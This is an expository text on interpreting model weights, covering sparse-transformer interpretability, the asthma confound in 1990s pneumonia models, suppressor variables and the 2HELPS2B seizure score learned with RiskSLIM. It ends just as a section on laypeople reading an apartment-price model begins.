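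In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed conditions for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test a condition, they restored the weight only where the condition held, and then only where it did not. A condition counted as good if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, the second recovered at most 25%, and the condition applied to no more than half of the text.

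On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights reliably passed in Gao and colleagues' model, 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. (The abstract's range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, doesn't match these results.) The rates depend heavily on which language model writes the conditions, but the ranking of the four models did not change. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine non-zero input weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a condition describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

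Sparse models have also grown. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, which still leaves at least roughly 40 million to read. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the method's main limitations.

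### Reading ordinary networks

Since the most capable models are not sparse, other researchers try to split ordinary weights into readable parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, each piece computes a weighted sum, v·x, and adds (v·x)u to the layer's output. A piece is much like a linear unit, except that its weights need not match those of any single neuron. Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. The method looks for a set in which each token needs as few pieces as possible and removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged.

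They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many pieces responded to a recognisable kind of text, and the researchers could edit some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But the account is incomplete. With only the pieces that mattered for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. A search program could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output.

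Single neurons may be easier to interpret than superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, a popular method for re-expressing a layer's activity using a larger set of features.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each piece of a weight matrix in bigger models to a feature of the model's activity. Cao and colleagues gave a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated another, and tested whether it could pick out the odd one. For pieces of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also applied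 their method to Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, but in these comparisons they split only one weight matrix per model.

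## The pneumonia model: what a weight says about the world

Every input to a model of pneumonia deaths has a name that doctors know, such as asthma or blood pressure, so a reader doesn't face the problem of unit 312. But a reader can still misinterpret the weights. In the 1990s, models trained on American hospital records associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that acted on it could have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

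### Eight models and one assumption

The records covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died in hospital. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to find patients whose risk was low enough for doctors to treat them at home. They trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 inputs, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-rays.

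The logistic regression used 20 inputs and nine interactions between pairs of them, while the neural network used all 46 inputs and had about 600 weights. Their accuracy was nearly the same. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each of the eight models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Cooper and colleagues calculated that showing a difference between logistic regression and another model would take at least 27,000 test patients, and in some comparisons over two million.

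One of the eight was a program that learns if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned it by counting a death among "low risk" patients more heavily than a needless admission. The doctors on the project wanted the death rate in the low-risk group to be at most about 1%. When a death counted 30 times as much as a needless admission, the rules rated 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died.

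All these patients were in hospital, so the records contained nothing about what happens to people treated at home. Both papers say they had to assume that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital is also very unlikely to die at home.

Asthma breaks that assumption. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner had learned a rule linking asthma to lower risk. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the rule, so the evidence for it comes from this later account, although Caruana was also an author of the 1997 paper.

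### Why the project chose logistic regression

The neural network was a strong candidate for the project's planned clinical trial. On another pneumonia dataset, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) On the 14,199 patients, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

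The researchers still considered the network too risky. They reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. They could have corrected this pattern, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the network would recommend treating them at home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

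Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the same data. An additive model has a curve for each input instead of a single weight, and theirs also had ten terms for pairs of inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.857, while logistic regression reached 0.843 and two less readable methods reached 0.846 and 0.849, so on this dataset the readable model was no less accurate. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these other two conditions, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

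### A correct prediction and a wrong inference

Some invented numbers show how the asthma weight can be correct and still dangerous. Suppose 6% of asthmatics die, all of them after intensive care, and 11% of other patients die. If asthma is the only input, logistic regression gives it a weight of

log(0.06/0.94) − log(0.11/0.89) = −0.66.

For predicting deaths at hospitals that keep treating patients this way, −0.66 is the right weight. Now suppose that 20% of asthmatics would die under ordinary care. A model of ordinary care would need a weight of

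log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.11/0.89) = +0.70.

The records can't supply this number, because no asthmatic in them received ordinary care.

Suppose the hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk is below 1%, and an asthmatic arrives whose other findings give a risk of 1.5%. The weight of −0.66 lowers the prediction to 0.8%, so she goes home. Her actual risk there is at least 3.0%, which is what a weight of +0.70 would predict. If someone sets the weight to zero, the prediction is 1.5% and she stays in the hospital, but the model still understates her risk by at least half. Medical knowledge justifies a positive weight but doesn't show how large it should be.

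*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding an input that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk, but this depends on the input. If it recorded whether a patient was in intensive care, the model would compare asthmatics in intensive care with the other patients there, many of whom were admitted because they were gravely ill. If 30% of those other patients died, the asthma weight would fall further, to −1.90, unless the other inputs measured how ill they were.

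### An input that only cancels noise

Asthma did at least go along with survival in these records. An input can also earn a large weight when it has no relationship to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

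x₁ = signal + heartbeat, x₂ = heartbeat.

The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. The second sensor gets a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the first sensor's, although it records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights as a map of the brain could cut in the wrong place.

An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable: it is unrelated to the outcome but earns a weight because it cancels noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a model has to correct for age to use it well. With invented numbers, suppose healthy people have a blood pressure of 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A good rule is then to diagnose the disease if

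blood pressure − 0.5 × age ≥ 110.

A 40-year-old with a pressure of 135 scores 115 and gets the diagnosis, while an 80-year-old with a pressure of 145 scores 105 and does not. Someone who read the −0.5 weight on age as a fact about the disease would conclude that old age protects against it.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best rule gives the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one. Rescaling by the standard deviations reduces the suppressor's weight to slightly less than half the informative input's, but not to zero, because the suppressor improves the rule. The score's correlation with the correct answer is 0.92 with the suppressor and 0.83 without it.

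### Multiplying by the covariance

Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the inputs' covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of inputs varies together. In the sensor example, let the signal and the heartbeat be independent, each with a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying gives

- first sensor: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
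- second sensor: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

These numbers, which Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern, are the covariances between each input and the unit's score. They correctly show that only the first sensor carries the signal.

The method works for linear models. If a model has several correlated outputs, the formula must also correct for those correlations, but for a single unit this correction only rescales the pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the pattern removes suppressors completely in linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear rule, when training does not penalise large weights. A penalty can leave some of a suppressor's effect in the pattern. If we fit the sensor example by minimising the squared error plus the sum of the squared weights, the weights become 0.4 and −0.2. The pattern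 is then 0.6 and 0.2, so the second sensor appears to carry some signal.

Whether to read the pattern or the weights depends on the question. The surgeon needs the pattern, but an auditor who wants to know how the unit uses x₂ needs the weight, because changing x₂ changes the score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that some popular importance measures, such as the loss of accuracy from shuffling an input's values, also assign importance to suppressors. Doing so is a mistake only if the reader takes the result as a fact about the brain or the disease.

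The pattern would not have exposed the asthma problem. Asthmatics in the records died less often, so asthma's covariance with the predicted risk would still be negative.

### Inputs that trade weight

When two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, models with very different weights can give almost the same predictions. Suppose urea and creatinine, two blood tests of kidney function, had a correlation of 0.99, which is higher than in real patients. The table gives the risk of death predicted by three logistic regressions, each with a bias of −2.1. Both test results are in standard deviations from their averages.

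| Urea, creatinine | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 1.1 and −0.1 | Weights −0.1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0, −1.1 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.0, 0.1 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 24.0% | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| 2.0, 2.1 | 48.8% | 47.3% | 50.2% |
| 2.0, 0.0 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 9.1% |

For the first four patients, the models agree to within three percentage points, although creatinine raises the risk in two of the models and lowers it in the third. Training data would determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. At a correlation of 0.99, each weight is about seven times as uncertain as it would be with uncorrelated inputs.

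The last patient has high urea and normal creatinine, as can happen with bleeding in the stomach. The three models disagree completely about this patient, and the training data would contain almost no similar patients from which to tell which model is right.

The pneumonia data contain an even stronger case. According to the 1997 list of inputs, one input counts how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. In a linear model, we could add 0.3 to the count's weight and subtract 0.3 from each disease's weight without changing any prediction. An asthma weight of +0.1 and a count weight of 0 would then become −0.2 and +0.3. A reader has to add the two weights to find out how asthma affects the score. The 2015 additive model also includes the count, so its asthma graph doesn't show the whole effect of asthma either.

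Adding interactions to a model can also change a weight's sign. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) studied childhood asthma in coastal Virginia. In a standard linear model, the pollutant sulphur dioxide seemed to protect children. In a model with interactions, its relative risk was 10% higher and the apparent protection disappeared. The researchers think its interactions with temperature and nitrogen dioxide may have contributed.

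### What a reader needs to know

The best argument for readable models is that they exposed the asthma error. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) adds that asthmatics would have lost priority for hospital beds if nobody had interpreted the model. But to recognize the error, the reader also had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. None of the 46 inputs records treatment, so the explanation about intensive care had to come from outside the model.

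Many laypeople would probably find the asthma weight suspicious. The weight on chest pain is harder to judge, even for a doctor, because its meaning depends on the input's label. The 2015 paper calls the input "history of chest pain", which suggests heart trouble. The 1997 list appears to describe the same input as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. The 1990s project had doctors and readable models, but according to Caruana and colleagues, its members did not recognise the problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease.

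Errors that look plausible are even harder to catch. In the additive model, risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, in ways that raise their risk of death. That would be the asthma problem in reverse, but few readers would question a model in which risk rises with age. Medical knowledge can also make noise look meaningful. The researchers suggest retirement as a reason for a smaller jump at 67, but concede that such details could come from overfitting.

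A reader can spot some problems without any medical knowledge. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120. No patient had a recorded value in that range because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

The researchers could also have found the asthma effect without readable weights, by giving the neural network pairs of patients who differed only in asthma. They could have tested all 46 inputs this way. But an input's effect in a neural network can vary from patient to patient, so they would have needed many pairs per input, whereas an additive model shows most of an input's effect in one graph.

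### Language models as reviewers

A language model could supply some of the medical knowledge that a lay reader lacks. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) reported in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models can describe, interpret and debug additive models, and they released a tool for this called TalkToEBM. The pneumonia model would be a poor test of this ability, because a language model's training data probably includes discussion of the asthma rule.

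In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could detect flaws they had deliberately introduced. They trained eight models, including two additive models of the kind used for pneumonia, on data from patients in a large stroke trial. They then made 24 flawed copies. In eight copies, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness. This is the same kind of error as the asthma weight. The other 16 underestimated the risk for a group of patients or had an arbitrary jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could not see the weights or curves, but it could query the model for predictions without limit.

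Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws in all three runs. It missed the smallest reversal every time, though that flaw was in a logistic regression and the sign of a single weight would have revealed it. When Astra found a flaw, it almost always listed it first. A script found all 24, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing the three kinds of flaw and had given it a list of established risk factors. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show what Astra would find without that hint.

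The false alarms are more worrying. Astra reported 113 effects in the wrong direction that Liu and Yang could check. Only 22 held on average across patients, and at least 21 of those were the planted reversals. Some of the others held for a minority of patients, but 62 did not appear in the models at all. On the additive models, Astra listed more than 22 problems per run. Most reports across the study concerned abrupt steps, which these models have by construction, and many of the steps were real but tiny. A doctor would have to sort through the list, although a program could first check each claim against the model.

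Liu and Yang also asked Astra for relationships that medical knowledge would not predict, and tested whether they held in patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 such relationships from the unflawed models, 11% held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. When they kept only relationships that passed a statistical test on the training data, 33% held, about the same as for a simple regression search (30%).

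This test can filter out noise, but it would not have caught the asthma error. Asthma would have kept predicting survival in later patients as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. Separating the effects of the disease from those of the treatment requires data on patients who received different care. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to randomly assign pneumonia patients to home treatment, so they proposed randomising which doctors would have access to a model's advice. Even that trial could have put asthmatics at risk if the asthma weight had not been corrected.

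## The 2HELPS2B seizure score: weights small enough to add in the head

2HELPS2B is a scoring system that estimates a hospital patient's risk of a seizure from six findings, each worth 1 or 2 points. The designers of a scoring system decide before training that the weights must be a few small whole numbers, whereas the pneumonia researchers inspected their logistic regression's weights after fitting it.

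Many seizures in critically ill patients have no outward signs. The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures* reports that, more than 75% of the time, doctors cannot detect them by observation. Hospitals therefore use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals benefit from knowing which patients need it longest.

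### Six findings

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, named the score after its findings.

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | a rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 hertz (cycles per second) | 1 |
| E | sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
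| L | lateralised periodic discharges, which repeat on one side of the brain, or one of two related patterns | 1 |
| P | "plus" features: extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | any earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and her EEG shows lateralised periodic discharges at 2.5 hertz. She gets one point for the earlier seizure, one for the pattern and one for its frequency. Her total is 3, which has a published seizure risk of 50%. If her EEG also showed brief rhythmic discharges, she would get two more points, raising her total to 5 and her risk to 88%.

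The published risks for totals of 0 to 5 are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and the risk for 6 or 7 is above 95%. They follow the formula

risk = 1/(1 + exp(3 − total)).

A total of 1 gives a seizure risk of 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. 2HELPS2B is a single sigmoid unit with five weights of 1, one weight of 2 and a bias of −3. Struck and colleagues do not print the bias, but −3 is the only whole number that reproduces their table.

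Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7, the same factor as a fast pulse in the bedside alarm. Brief rhythmic discharges are worth two points, so they multiply the odds by about 7.4.

The whole numbers also make a cut-off easy to put into words. A patient reaches 2 points if she has brief rhythmic discharges or any two of the other five findings. This rule is similar to the counting rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from their DNA network.

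### Predicted and observed risk

The 2017 data came from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals, with 5,427 recordings of at least six hours. About 12.5% of the recordings contained a seizure. (The counts in the paper's own calibration graph add up to 5,742 recordings, and several of its percentages fit that number better.)

Struck and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. The average AUC was 0.819, and the average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed risk, was 2.7%. A regression with 21 inputs and unrounded weights did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%.

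Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) later ran a stronger test in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*. They applied the unchanged score to 2,111 new patients at six centres, 22.3% of whom had a seizure. The AUC was 0.804. The calibration error was 4.0%, below the 5% limit they had set, although its confidence interval reached 6.2%.

| Total points | Predicted risk | Observed in 2017 | Observed in 2020 |
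|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | – |

The score underestimated the risk at 2 points by the same amount in both groups. This barely affects the average error, because more than 80% of the 2017 recordings had 0 or 1 point. The whole-number weights may partly explain the underestimate. 2HELPS2B adds exactly 1 to the log-odds for each point, but in the 2017 data the log-odds rose by about 1.5 from 0 to 1 point, by 1.3 from 1 to 2, and by only about 0.8 for each further point.

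The figures in the table use findings from the entire recording, some of which may have appeared only after the first seizure. The 2020 team therefore also calculated the score from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure during that hour. This one-hour score had a calibration error of 4.2%. Seizures later occurred in 3.1% of patients with no points, 12.0% of those with one and 26.6% of those with two or more. Struck and colleagues recommend one hour of EEG for the first group, 12 hours for the second and at least 24 for the third.

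This is good evidence that the score works in hospitals like these. However, several of the score's developers took part in the validation, and any finding missing from a patient's records was counted as absent.

Other researchers have since tried the score in new settings. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 670 routine EEGs in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is also related to recovery and death in hospital. The developers chose the points to predict seizures, so there is no reason to expect the same weights to be the best for predicting death.

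### Equal points, unequal danger

Lateralised periodic discharges and an earlier seizure each add one point to the score, but they do not indicate the same risk. In the 2017 data, 44% of recordings with lateralised periodic discharges contained a seizure, compared with 23% of recordings from patients with an earlier seizure.

One reason is that the L point also covers two weaker patterns, each with a seizure rate of 28%. Another is that a weight describes the effect of a finding when the other inputs are held fixed. Considered alone, brief rhythmic discharges were associated with 18.8 times the odds of a seizure, but their two points multiply the odds by only 7.4. Patients with these discharges probably tend to have other findings that also add points.

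Two doctors can also add correctly and get different totals, because the two papers define the findings differently. Suppose an EEG shows slow rhythmic waves over both sides of the brain (generalised rhythmic delta activity) at 2.5 hertz, with fast activity on top. By the 2017 description, this pattern scores one point for frequency and one for plus features, so the risk is 27%. The 2020 paper excludes the pattern from both findings, so the patient scores zero and the risk is 5%.

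Under the 2020 definition, plus features count only when they accompany one of the L patterns. A patient who gets the P point therefore always gets the L point too, but readers can't tell this from the weights.

### Learning whole-number weights

The points came from a training method called RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe in detail. It looks for the weights and bias that minimise

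(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights).

Here n is the number of recordings, sᵢ is the weighted sum for recording i including the bias, and yᵢ is +1 if the recording contains a seizure and −1 if it does not. For 2HELPS2B, the weights had to be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and at most six of them could be nonzero.

The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. A recording with a seizure adds 0.13 to the sum if the predicted risk was 88%, but 3.05 if it was 4.7%. The second part adds a constant, C₀, for each input with a nonzero weight. If C₀ is 0.01, an input keeps its weight only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

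For 2HELPS2B, the developers also required that no weight have a sign that contradicts medical knowledge, so the method could not produce a score in which an earlier seizure lowers the risk. The same requirement would have kept the asthma weight in the pneumonia model from going negative, but might well have left it at zero. Because the method could not have produced signs that contradict medical knowledge, the sensible signs in 2HELPS2B don't by themselves show that the data support that knowledge.

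With 24 candidate inputs, there are more than 8 trillion ways to choose six and give each a non-zero weight from −10 to 10. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by using the shape of the loss, which curves upwards like a bowl. A flat plane touching the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM combines many such planes to get a lower limit on the loss for a whole region of possible weights. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best score found so far, it can discard the region. Once no region remains, it has proved that no permitted score fits the training data better than the best one it found.

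Proving that a score is the best possible can take longer than finding it. In an artificial test with 20 inputs and 50,000 cases, RiskSLIM found a good score after 9 minutes and the best one after 234 minutes, then spent the remaining time trying to prove that no other score was better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) estimates that the performance of general-purpose software for such problems has improved a thousandfold to a millionfold since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

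FasterRisk, a 2022 method, uses an approximate search over whole-number weights (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*). This saves time because the search can stop when it finds a good score, while an exact search has to rule out better ones.

SLIM, an earlier relative of RiskSLIM, minimises the share of wrong yes/no answers. It therefore trains a linear threshold unit, while RiskSLIM trains a sigmoid unit. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) shows that whole-number weights can classify the training cases as accurately as any other weights if the permitted range of whole numbers is wide enough. This fits the bedside alarm, where very different weights gave the same decisions.

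### What rounding loses

Developers of medical scores often fit a logistic regression and then round its weights. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would all become 0. In one test in Ustun and Rudin's 2016 paper, which involved predicting who would open a bank account after a sales call, rounding removed every input, so the score gave everyone a probability of 11.9%. Its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, because 11.3% of people did open an account, but it could not distinguish one person from another.

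Developers sometimes scale up all the weights so that the largest is 5 before rounding, to keep small weights from rounding to zero. This makes the sigmoid too steep. If we multiplied the weights and bias of 2HELPS2B by 2.5, patients would stay in the same order, but the risk for one point would fall from 12% to 0.7%, and the risk for five points would rise from 88% to 99.3%.

Ustun and Rudin compared these methods on the seizure data when the doctors wanted a shorter score with at most four inputs.

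| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| regression, not rounded | 4.4% | 0.742 |
| regression, rounded | 7.0% | 0.743 |
| regression, scaled up and rounded | 12.4% | 0.761 |
| regression, every weight set to 1 or −1 | 24.6% | 0.759 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.5% | 0.801 |

Rounding made the predicted risks much less accurate but did little harm to the ranking of patients. RiskSLIM's better AUC must then come mostly from choosing better inputs, since even the unrounded regression ranked patients less well. RiskSLIM achieved this while meeting practical requirements that the other four models did not meet, such as a limit on how many frequency cut-offs a doctor has to check.

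The 24.6% error for equal weights looks larger than it needs to be. It arises because the method treats the sum of the points as log-odds, so each point must multiply the odds by 2.7. CHADS₂, a stroke score with points chosen by an expert panel, has a separate risk table in which each point multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. A hospital could make such a table for any crude score. Ustun and Rudin tried a similar correction on rounded scores, which improved calibration but could not restore the information lost in rounding.

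Careful rounding can also come close to RiskSLIM. Ustun and Rudin trained 1,100 regressions, rounded each one, adjusted the whole numbers to reduce the loss, and kept the best result. On four of six public datasets, this method's AUC was within 0.003 of RiskSLIM's. It did much worse on the seizure data when the model had to meet all the doctors' requirements, with an AUC of 0.745.

### When equal weights are enough

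Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite a 1979 paper by Dawes for the finding that additive models with equal weights often perform about as well as optimally weighted ones. The equal-weight AUC of 0.759 in the seizure comparison fits that pattern.

A short calculation shows why this can work. If the bedside alarm's four signs, weighted 3, 2, 2 and 1, are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the original score and a plain count of the signs is 0.94. If the signs tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, it rises to 0.98.

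The result depends on the signs of the weights and on how similar they are in size. If the true weight of the last sign were −1 and the count still added a point for it, the correlation with independent signs would be 0.71. If the true weights were 10, 1, 1 and 1, it would be 0.64. The inputs also need comparable scales, unlike age in years and a yes/no sign. And a high correlation doesn't guarantee the same decisions, as "2 of 4" showed for the bedside alarm.

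Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues deliberately use equal weights. In their system, AgentScore, a language model proposes yes/no rules, such as a limit on a measurement, a ratio of two measurements or a change over time. A conventional program then tests each rule on patient data, removes redundant ones and assembles a short checklist in which each rule is worth one point. They report that AgentScore outperformed existing ways of building scores on eight prediction tasks from two intensive-care databases. It also ranked patients better than established guideline scores on two further tasks with outside data.

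One of their checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person:

- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years
- FEV₁ is at most 50%
- FEV₁ is at most 30%
- the patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

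Two points put a patient at high risk. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less meets both the second and third rules, so this measurement alone is enough. Although the rules have equal weights, the checklist in effect counts a very low FEV₁ twice.

### Thresholds and decisions

A score usually leads to an action, such as 24 hours of monitoring, so the cut-offs matter as much as the points. In *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) learn the points and cut-offs together for a Johns Hopkins tool that sorts hospital patients into low, medium and high risk of falling.

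Ganjkhanloo and colleagues face a version of the asthma problem. If a patient received precautions and did not fall, nobody knows whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. They leave these patients out of the training data. They label patients who fell despite precautions as high risk, and patients who did not fall and had no intensive precautions as low risk.

The penalty for a mistake grows with the distance between the predicted and true categories, and is larger for underestimating risk. For example, suppose the penalty is the squared distance for an overestimate and twice that for an underestimate. If low and high risk are a distance of 2 apart, the penalty for calling a high-risk patient low risk is 2 × 2² = 8, and the penalty for calling a low-risk patient high risk is 4.

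No training patient has a medium-risk label, so the method could place the two cut-offs next to each other and eliminate the middle category. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimum gap, such as the 8 points that might separate the categories in an existing tool. People therefore largely choose the width of the middle category, even though the software sets the cut-offs.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, optimise the value of the resulting decisions directly. If a hospital acts when the risk is at least p, the net benefit is

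TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of patients. A hospital that acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each correct one, so each false alarm counts as one ninth of a correct alarm.

At that threshold, a hospital using 2HELPS2B would act on any score of 1 or more. Based on the 2017 counts, it would flag roughly 630 recordings with a seizure and 2,000 without, for a net benefit of about 0.07 per recording, compared with about 0.03 if it flagged every recording. The score's error at 2 points would not affect this hospital, because the predicted 27% and the observed 34% are both well above 10%, but it would affect a hospital that acts at 30%.

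Chi and Birbil's method adds up the net benefit at several thresholds and learns a separate whole-number cut-off for each. They report that it matched or outperformed SLIM, RiskSLIM and several other methods on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds a score from many small corrections. Each correction splits the patients at one cut-off on one input and adjusts their points to reduce the remaining error. The method then merges corrections that use the same cut-off. On four classification tasks, its scores had 17 rules on average, compared with 41 for AutoScore, an earlier method that turns regression weights into points. Its AUC was higher than AutoScore's by 0.002 to 0.023, but plain logistic regression did better on three of the four tasks.

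Their example is a heart failure score whose points are decimals. A 72-year-old man who smokes gets 1.6 for age, 0.4 for sex and 1.1 for smoking, and the doctor then adds points for three more inputs. Most people could add these on paper, but few would want to do it in their heads at a bedside.

### Adding up and understanding

A clinician who has identified the six findings can add up the points, which total at most seven. Ustun and Rudin write that decision-makers often find scores of this kind easy to use and understand, and AgentScore defines a score as memorable if its rules are yes/no, equally weighted and simply built. These assumptions are reasonable, but evidence for them has to come from users. Ustun and Rudin wrote in 2014 that a model that is clear to one audience may be impossible for another to interpret.

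A neurologist could add the points correctly and still misread the result. If a patient has 3 points and a risk of 50%, she might assume that each finding accounts for about 17 percentage points. Without one of them, the predicted risk would be 27%, which is 23 percentage points lower. She might also expect a drug that clears epileptiform discharges from the EEG to lower the risk by that amount. But the weight on these discharges, like the one on asthma, doesn't show what a change in treatment would do. Tests with clinicians, such as those on the QCancer score, would show how common these mistakes are.

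A patient's relative could check that 1 + 1 + 1 makes 3 as easily as a neurologist could, but would have to trust the neurologist on two of the three points because they depend on recognizing EEG patterns. The people who entered the 2017 data had to complete training on these patterns and pass an examination.

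## Apartment prices: laypeople given a linear model

The 2HELPS2B score is easy to add up because its weights are 1s and a 2. Most linear models have less convenient weights, and the people they affect usually have no training in reading them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople, recruited from online workers in the United States, estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Only some of them could see the model's weights. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

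### The model and the task

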